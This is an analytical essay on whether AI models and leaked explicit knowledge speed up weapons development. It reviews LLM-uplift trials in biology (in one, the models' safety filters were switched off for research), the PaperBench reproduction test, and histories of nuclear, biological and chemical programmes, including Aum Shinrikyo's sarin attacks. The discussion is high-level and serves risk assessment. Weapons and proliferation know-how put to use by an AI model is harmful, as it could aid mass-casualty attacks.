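*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google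 and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added towards the end. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. On the main measure, completion of the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

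The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. They estimate that, at the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could have missed a fairly important effect.

Other results suggest that the models did help somewhat. Of the people who had them, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those who didn't, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Using an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they devised after seeing the results, they estimated that the models made success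 on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A huge benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, at least for beginners in these conditions, but a moderate one is quite possible.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and professional forecasters who had made predictions. Several lowered their estimates of the current risk. Forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, so they overestimated both the beginners and the models.

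### Answering questions and doing the work

These modest results contrast with how the same generation of models did on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about laboratory problems, the best model in 2025 answered 43.8 percent correctly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists answered 22.1 percent correctly in their own areas. METR says that o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, outperformed 94 percent of the virologists.

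Beginners can also do very well when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Only some participants were randomly assigned to their groups, but the effect is probably too large for this to account for all of it.

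The two multiples, 4.16 and 1.4, are not directly comparable because the first measures accuracy on questions and the second measures success in a laboratory. Still, with similar models and similarly inexperienced people, the benefit was obvious in answers to questions but hard to detect in laboratory work.

Part of the explanation is that an expert who writes a test question has already described the problem in the right terms and included the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what went wrong, which details matter or whether the model's answer makes sense. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices did not get all the help the models could give.

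Results also depend on the form of the question. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models it compared beat the average human score of 40 percent on 350 virology questions. But every model scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs, on 108 questions that required them to find the fault in a laboratory protocol and explain in their own words how to correct it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test closer to daily laboratory work. Its 100 tasks require AI agents to interpret raw experimental data, where results may be ambiguous or contradictory.

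Tacit knowledge is another possible explanation. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment better than text can. An early version of the Los Alamos study used a model with speech and vision, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

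But missing hand skills were only part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before assembling them. That choice requires only analysis, so a language model ought to be good at it.

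Rodriguez and colleagues found that 29 people in the AI group had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 41 percent. The original count had put the number who chose correctly at 56, but many of those people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. That count would have given a success rate of 21 percent and suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. Some failures came from bad advice, and the researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

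This weakens the claim that the trial showed tacit knowledge to be a lasting barrier, because better models can remove errors of analysis without anyone becoming more skilful. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the others already, in which case the others' success rate would have been below 41 percent even with perfect advice.

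### Limits of the laboratory trials

Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory, materials and hourly pay. They did not have to buy anything, set up a workspace or combine the tasks into a single project, all of which would make a real project harder. The trial therefore cannot show whether a beginner could get that far independently.

The trial's rules also prevented participants from working as a determined group would. They could not study at home, ask an experienced person for help or work together, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The trial cannot show whether, with more time, the AI users would have turned their small lead on individual steps into more completed tasks or got stuck at the same points.

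The subjects were beginners, whereas a state or a well-funded group would recruit trained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though it expects them to be considerably harder to run. Experts would be harder to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

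Trials also take so long that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes a new trial about every six months. Most earlier laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence that its model helped.

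Companies therefore often test written plans instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a hypothetical biological project with one of two models. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. Its laboratory trials with more capable models were still at an early stage in November 2026. For now, the best evidence about practical work comes from models more than a year old.

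### Rebuilding an AI paper from its text

AI research requires no skill with laboratory equipment, and a competent reader can turn a paper into code and run it. If explicit knowledge is enough in any field, it should be enough in this one. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tested this by asking AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without using the original code. An AI judge graded the attempts against 8,316 criteria that the papers' authors had helped to write.

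The best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent on average. On three of the papers, OpenAI also tested people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD. After 48 hours their best attempts averaged 41 percent, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's o1. Each score is the share of criteria met, so 41 percent means a partly successful reproduction.

Even trained people therefore needed more than two days to turn a paper into a complete working result. They also had a list of clarifications that OpenAI supplied with each paper, which an ordinary reader would not have. But people can often recover the missing knowledge by experimenting. A failed run on a computer is inexpensive and gives a result quickly, whereas a beginner in biology may lose days to a mistake. AI agents can also repeat the attempt many times. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to how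 long the difficulty will last, particularly as the models have improved a great deal since then.

The test used only papers that an agent could reproduce with very modest computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and largely unpublished methods. An agent that reproduced all 20 papers perfectly would have shown that it can work from published research, but not that its owner could obtain the chips or run a project of that size.

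## Histories of weapons programmes that copied or failed

Real weapons programmes had to find their own money, materials and staff, whereas the experimenters provided these. Several also started with another country's secret designs, so their histories show how much explicit knowledge helps a follower that has to do everything else itself.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons depend partly on tacit knowledge, which disappears if the people who have it die without training anyone else. If every country stopped designing bombs for about two generations, a government that wanted them again would still have the drawings and would know that a bomb was possible, but it would have to redo much of the work of inventing them. The paper argues that the weapons would have been "uninvented" in this qualified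 sense.

### What the designers could not write down

The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, expected bomb design to be easy once somebody had produced the fissile material. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that for this reason Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan allowed for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial.

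The growth of Los Alamos from 43 people to 3,000 overstates how much of the difficulty was tacit, because some of the growth had other causes. The laboratory took on plutonium purification, and in 1944 it had to abandon one design after discovering an unexpected property of plutonium made in reactors. That property was a fact of physics that anyone could write down once it was known, so a later programme would not face all of the same difficulty.

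MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that a recruit with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and gave up. Their computer programs were only approximations, and they were pleased if a test's yield came within 25 percent of the prediction. One designer estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

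The interviewees had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that they needed tests to maintain that judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban agreed about the role of judgement, as did the laboratories' computer specialists. A more serious limitation is that almost all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons that left little room for error. A crude first bomb leaves more room, as MacKenzie and Spinardi accept, so it may require much less of this expertise.

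The United States has since lost a small part of its weapons knowledge. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how the country failed to reproduce a material it had used in warheads in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that tacit knowledge can disappear, although some of the missing knowledge was explicit and nobody had kept it. It also shows that a rich country can recover the knowledge for a small fraction of what it spends on nuclear weapons.

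### Attempts to copy the first American bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. This was part of a much larger collection of stolen material. According to a passage reproduced in *Notes on Dark Sun*, a Soviet physicist who joined the atomic espionage department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes.

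The Soviet designers decided to copy the American bomb because they knew that it worked. They had a stolen description of it but no contact with anyone who had built it. Yuli Khariton, who led them, asked for 70 people to staff the new design centre. Officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that the stolen information hardly reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The Soviet Union tested the bomb in 1949, four years after receiving the description, which was slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken.

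In those four years, the Soviet Union also had to build an entire plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the record does not separate this work from bomb design, so nobody can tell how long the design would have taken if plutonium had been available from the start. The stolen documents did save some effort, because the Soviet Union did not have to pursue as many alternatives at once as the Americans had. Although the Soviet team had to relearn so much, it still finished about four years before the date American intelligence considered most likely.

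Britain's post-war atomic programme had explicit knowledge and experienced people. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered so much. The scientists knew what a finished bomb should look like but had not worked in every part of Los Alamos, so they often didn't know how to make the components. In 1944 British planners had expected a staff of fewer than 400 for all their post-war atomic research. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

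Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, five years after the project began. The British changed the design they were copying, partly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union even though it had veterans of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union had only documents from it. If personal contact were the decisive factor, Britain should have been faster. Stalin gave his programme top priority, whereas other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had fewer resources for producing fissile material.

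The United States also struggled when it opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, at Livermore, which later ran the Nth Country Experiment. Few of Livermore's staff had designed a weapon before, but those with clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, and the laboratory could use the national stock of fissile material. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed. One explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device was left standing. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

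Because Livermore did not have to make fissile material, its failures are better evidence about design skill than the Soviet and British delays. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying new ideas. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call evidence against a strong version of their own argument. A newcomer can apparently manage without an experienced designer's judgement if it is cautious and uses a proven approach, but may not if it is more ambitious.

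### Pakistan and Libya

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China tested in 1966. Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design, and Dennis thinks the help hardly sped up its programme. The evidence is much thinner than for Britain or the Soviet Union because it comes from officials' remarks and press reports about a secret programme. Nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without Chinese help.

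The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme, offered Libya a weapon design and apparently promised a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, including the means to shape the fissile material. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated it. Muammar Gaddafi's government had already bought advanced conventional weapons that its own forces could not use, and a working nuclear complex would have left it dependent on Khan for every skill. The complete system never arrived, and Libya renounced its programme in 2003, so the programme's failure may owe as much to diplomacy as to missing skills.

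| Programme | What it received | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Detailed description of the American bomb | Successful test after four years |
| Britain | Veterans of Los Alamos and their written recollections | Successful test after five years, with a modified design |
| Livermore | All Los Alamos documents; fissile material | Two failed tests in 1953; first success in 1955 |
| Pakistan | Chinese design and, reportedly, uranium for two bombs | Several years to master the design |
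| Libya | Part of a promised complete system | Gave up without a weapon |

### Slower, but not stopped

Dennis concludes from these cases that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He calls the missing knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and cites North Korea as a country that succeeded because it made the bomb a priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi would largely agree. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, and hope that it would give other countries time to notice a government rebuilding its arsenal.

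Friction can also fall over time, because manufacturers can build a skill into a machine. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on a single technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. The method later became standard, and laboratories now buy a PCR machine and learn to operate it. Similarly, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator, in the 1930s often had to recruit somebody who had worked on one at Berkeley, whereas a factory can now buy an accelerator.

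MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that buying equipment can replace skill in a weapons programme as completely as it did with PCR machines. Iraq bought a great deal of suitable equipment abroad before 1991, but a shortage of skilled people still held it back. The cases differ because PCR machines had thousands of ordinary customers who wanted something reliable and easy to use, and nobody makes such products for bomb makers. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore likely to fall fastest where civilian demand is high. AI is an extreme case, since it has a huge civilian market and a downloaded model already contains the results of its developers' skill.

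States that follow can also acquire tacit knowledge through ordinary education. Physics Today reports that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad, usually to civilian laboratories, and brought them home. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to stay in Russia, but neither country looked closely at who was coming to Russia to learn. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

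Every success also makes the next attempt a little easier by proving that the task is feasible. Many French officials had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain did it. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, partly because it was unsure that one would work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, although France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for the first bomb than for later steps.

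### Biological and chemical weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* describes a close Soviet parallel to the nuclear copying cases. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In the 1980s it moved production of an anthrax weapon from older military sites in Russia to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant had the documents, but it still needed several years and the help of experienced staff from the older sites to produce the weapon.

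Stepnogorsk is stronger evidence about tacit knowledge than the Soviet atomic bomb, because the same government owned both the old and new sites and wanted the transfer to succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty in such programmes to management. For example, secrecy kept teams apart, so they could not learn from one another. A small group would avoid some of these problems but would also lack the Soviet Union's specialists. Stepnogorsk did eventually produce the weapon, so here too the difficulty only delayed it.

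Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had around 10,000 members in Japan, some of them trained scientists, and plenty of money. Its leaders pursued biological weapons from about 1990 and made several attacks with them, none of which caused a confirmed death. They began serious work on chemical weapons in 1993. By common estimates, the chemical programme involved dozens of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. Within about a year the group had made enough sarin, a nerve agent, to attack the city of Matsumoto. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground. The two attacks killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. The factory the group built to mass-produce sarin never worked properly.

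Aum, a wealthy group with its own scientists, failed completely with biological weapons and produced only limited amounts of chemical weapons, yet these were enough for mass murder. People cite this record as proof both that terrorists can build such weapons and that they cannot, but it fits neither claim well. The same leaders ran both programmes, so a general lack of money or determination cannot explain the difference. However, Aum's chemists may have been better than its biologists, and a single group cannot show that biology is always harder. Police raids began two days after the Tokyo attack, so nobody can know what Aum would have achieved with more time.

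### Which cases become history

The known cases probably make those who tried to copy existing weapons look more successful than they were, because historians can only study programmes that somebody later had a reason to investigate. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology covers only countries that got the bomb, so it cannot show how often determined governments fail. Some failures are well documented because outsiders gained access, as inspectors did in Iraq and Libya and the police did at Aum Shinrikyo's compound. A government or group that quietly gave up after a year may leave no public record.

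A weapon may also require fewer people and less time than the historical record suggests. Nearly every documented nuclear programme aimed to build an arsenal, and some of its effort went into learning how to build better bombs later. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could make a crude weapon if it somehow obtained fissile material. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which stressed how many kinds of specialist the group would need. No group is known to have tried, so the histories do not settle the matter. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that South Africa's fairly small programme took some short cuts of this kind. American intelligence could still follow it in reasonable detail.

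Case histories can disprove general claims: the Soviet and British programmes show that even a very detailed design does not let a competent country copy a bomb in a few months. Histories can also reveal obstacles that nobody had predicted, as at Los Alamos. But they do not show how long a programme would have taken with different information, because each programme happened only once. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that their cases cannot support any estimate of how many months or years it takes to design a bomb. They also call their conclusion tentative because most historians of these programmes had not asked whether the missing knowledge was tacit or explicit knowledge from another field, such as metallurgy.

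### Espionage and China's stealth fighter

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli make the best case that difficulty can protect a technological lead, and does so better now than a century ago. They attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Any component or piece of software may interfere with others in ways engineers discover only by testing.

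The knowledge engineers gain stays in the company, spread across many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. A defector can take only a small part of that knowledge abroad, and stolen drawings omit much of the rest. A country that copies a weapon needs its own laboratories, test facilities and experienced workforce before it can use what it steals. The Gillis call this absorptive capacity.

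To test this, they compare two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of serious experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British shells.

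China had far more help in copying the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States introduced in 2005. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft. It obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, bought engines and radars to study, and received technical assistance from Russia and Israel. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine. China's counterpart, the J-20, entered service in 2017 after about twenty years of work, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken. According to Gilli and Gilli, it still had worse engines than the F-22 and was easier to detect.

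This is strong evidence that a follower can steal a great deal of explicit knowledge and still remain years behind. The same could happen to a follower that stole an AI developer's code and research notes but still had to train its own model, though not to one that stole the finished weights.

The comparison between Germany and China is less conclusive. Germany was new to battleships, but it already had some of the world's best steelmakers and chemical companies, and the Gillis credit these for much of its success. China began with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so it may have taken longer partly because it started further behind, not only because fighters are more complex than battleships. The evidence on the J-20 is also incomplete because its performance is secret. The Gillis had to infer problems with its most advanced software from reported trouble with a simpler system.

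Their figures on cost are weaker still. They put China's saving at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. In any case, the price of an aircraft also depends on wages and production numbers. They cite an American estimate that resuming production of the F-22, which ended in 2011, would cost $10 billion. Some of that cost may reflect lost skills, but a closed production line would need new tools and suppliers even if everybody remembered how to build the aircraft.

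Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepts the argument for very complex systems but doubts how far it extends. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he points out that many industrialised countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, whose spread seems to depend more on norms than on difficulty. A follower may therefore not need to match the leader's best system, because it can choose an easier weapon against the same target, such as a missile against an aircraft carrier. The Gillis acknowledge that some of these weapons are comparatively cheap and simple.

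China has made a lot of progress since 2019. By the mid-2020s it had more J-20s than the United States had F-22s, and was fitting new J-20s with Chinese engines. In December 2024 two more advanced Chinese designs flew in public view. Commentators still disagree about quality. The Asia Times opinion article *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) argues that the United States is far ahead in stealth aircraft. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* argues that Chinese fighters need not be better than American ones, because China intends them to coordinate its other forces.

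China kept copying despite the difficulty. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes a military that still devotes most of its technical effort to absorbing inventions from elsewhere, through purchases, reverse engineering, theft and cooperation with civilian industry. The Gillis argued only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it would fail. The record so far supports their claim about time. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. That was a long lead by the standards of 1906, but it ended with China producing stealth fighters in large numbers.

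## Comparisons of nuclear programmes across countries

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans listed every government that had tried to build nuclear weapons and compared the results. He found that, contrary to what most analysts expected, countries that started later, when much more of the science was public, took longer and usually failed.

### Seventeen projects

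Hymans began with a list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way that separates states that merely explored the idea of a bomb from those that decided to pursue one, and he kept only the second group. He removed Argentina because his own research had found that it never had a weapons project. He added Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, and Syria, whose project became known only in 2007. He timed each project from the decision to build a bomb until the first successful test, the deployment of untested weapons, or the decision to give up.

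| Country | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Bomb after 3 years |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Bomb after 4 years |
| Britain | 1946 | Bomb after 6 years |
| France | 1954 | Bomb after 6 years |
| China | 1955 | Bomb after 9 years |
| Israel | 1958 | Bomb after 15 years |
| India | 1964 | Explosion after 10 years |
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up after 33 years |
| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up after 8 years |
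| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb after 18 years |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb after 5 years |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up after 13 years |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up after 12 years |
| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb after 29 years |
| Iraq | 1982 | Ended after 9 years |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided after 26 years |
| Syria | 2001 | Ended after 6 years |

All seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. If the starting date made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that all seven projects that had not produced a bomb were among the later ten.

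The difference in success rates is therefore probably not due to chance, but the seventeen-year average is much less reliable. It comes from three projects that took 5, 18 and 29 years, and South Africa's was faster than most of the early projects. Some dates are also debatable. Many historians think Israel had usable weapons by 1967, which would make its project six years shorter. Hymans dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure. Neither choice of date changes the overall pattern, and Hymans says other lists of projects show the same trend.

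A bigger difficulty is that the unsuccessful projects ended in different ways, and only some of these outcomes are evidence that the government could not have built a bomb. South Korea stopped under American pressure. The 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's main effort, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Libya and Yugoslavia had made little progress when they gave up.

No other country has built nuclear weapons since Hymans published his count. North Korea's project was very slow but eventually worked. In 2013, one reviewer of Hymans's book mocked the country's warheads for not exploding reliably, but in 2017 North Korea tested a far more powerful device.

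Iran is the doubtful case. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021, according to Iran International. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* lists 36 groups of its oldest type of centrifuge and 46 other groups running by May 2025. Iran may have been days from being able to make bomb-grade uranium quickly when Israel bombed the enrichment complex near Natanz that June, according to Scientific American's *Uranium Enrichment Explained*. It still had no known weapon in December 2026, 41 years after Hymans's starting date.

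The count therefore remains three out of ten, but Iran no longer seems unable to master the technology. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted its weapons work in 2003, and if they were right, its long delay was partly by choice.

### Why Hymans blames management

Hymans argues again in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that technical difficulty did not mainly decide whether nuclear projects succeeded. If it had, the early projects should have been slower and more prone to failure than later ones, which could read about what the pioneers had to discover and buy equipment that once did not exist. Instead, the early projects were quicker and failed less often, so he looks for a cause that got worse after 1970.

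He rejects several explanations for the slowdown. Lack of nuclear experience doesn't fit, because most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years before they sought a bomb, while the first three nuclear powers had no such experience. The choice between uranium and plutonium doesn't fit either, because most countries tried both and neither was consistently easier. He also rules out the NPT. It came into force at about the right time, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, long after the slowdown had begun. Inspectors and Western intelligence both missed Iraq's huge programme until after the Gulf War.

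Poverty doesn't explain why some countries' nuclear projects failed. The countries that failed were richer on average when their projects began, with an income per person of $5,520, compared with $3,773 in the countries that succeeded (both in 1990 international dollars).

The remaining explanation is management. Hymans argues that a bomb project works when its scientists have enough resources, control their own work and want it to succeed. Governments with strong professional bureaucracies tend to allow this. In what he calls neopatrimonial states, a powerful leader treats the administration as his own and can easily overrule the experts and promote flatterers. The more such a leader wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere. Most of the early projects were in states with professional bureaucracies, and most of the later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

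Even if management had no effect, the success rate could have fallen despite a lower technical barrier, because the countries still trying were weaker. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which built their bombs first, had some of the world's strongest scientific and industrial establishments. The countries left to try after 1970 were mostly less capable, partly because many of the more capable ones had chosen not to.

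Income per person is a poor measure of a country's ability to build a bomb. China and India were poor but had many scientists and engineers, while Libya had oil money but very few. Hymans's data are strong evidence that money and published science were not enough for a programme to succeed. They are weaker evidence that programmes failed because of poor management rather than a shortage of skilled people and industry.

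### China and Iraq

Hymans tests his explanation on two countries that seem to contradict it. China in the 1950s was poor, isolated and politically chaotic, yet it exploded a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put professional skill before political loyalty, which was unusual in Mao's government. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on farms and badly disrupted China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans thinks the bomb project would have been badly disrupted too if Nie had been merely competent.

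The submarine project is a useful comparison because China ran it in the same period as the bomb project. But the Soviet Union gave China substantial help with the bomb until 1959, so the nine years it took to build do not measure what good management could do alone.

By the 1991 war, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade on its nuclear programme and produced no highly enriched uranium of its own. Many experts thought Saddam Hussein's dictatorship had been months from a bomb, because inspectors found such large secret facilities after the war. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that, without the war, Iraq might have had a bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date is too early. He says the scientists began with enthusiasm after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but lost it as the leadership bullied and divided them.

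Three specialists review Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). One of them, Gaurav Kampani, disputes its account of Iraq. He says Hymans's own evidence shows that Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. The worst interference came only after Saddam's son-in-law took over in 1987. Kampani puts more weight on the scientist in charge, who insisted on an unproven approach to enrichment and kept his teams apart, and on Iraq's shortage of skilled people and industry. He also asks why the same dictatorship managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

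Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which unusual people can overcome or make worse. This makes his theory more plausible but harder to disprove. If China succeeded because an exceptional general protected its scientists, and Iraq failed partly because a scientist managed badly, the type of government predicts a programme's success less well than the theory first suggests.

Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, makes a similar point about the early projects. The Soviet Union, under a dictator, had the second-fastest project in history. The United States had the fastest, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann thinks fighting a world war explains much of the American speed.

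Across all the projects, the correlation between that index and how efficiently they ran has a strength of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would account for about a third of the variation in efficiency. (Hymans first printed 0.77 and later corrected it.) Hymans calls the index very crude and relies mainly on his case studies.

### Kemp's centrifuge study

R. Scott Kemp, who co-wrote the 2008 study of centrifuges with Wood and Glaser, also examined which countries could make the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb, rather than which countries got one. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. The machine has hardly changed, while ordinary manufacturing has improved everywhere.

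Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, though he put the number of programmes at 21 in an interview with MIT News' *3 Questions*. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and modest technical means. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that 13 of the 20 built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two counts may use slightly different criteria, but both are about two thirds of the countries.

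According to Kemp, the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. American officials had earlier thought it was much higher. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes analysts who expected non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt to need about eight years and help from a more advanced country. These analysts also thought such a country would have difficulty hiding a centrifuge plant completely, whereas Kemp considers secret plants enormously difficult to detect.

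Although Kemp and Hymans reach different conclusions, neither thinks export bans explain why so few countries have the bomb. Both think poor organisation can stop a project even when it has access to the technology. Kemp says a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions.

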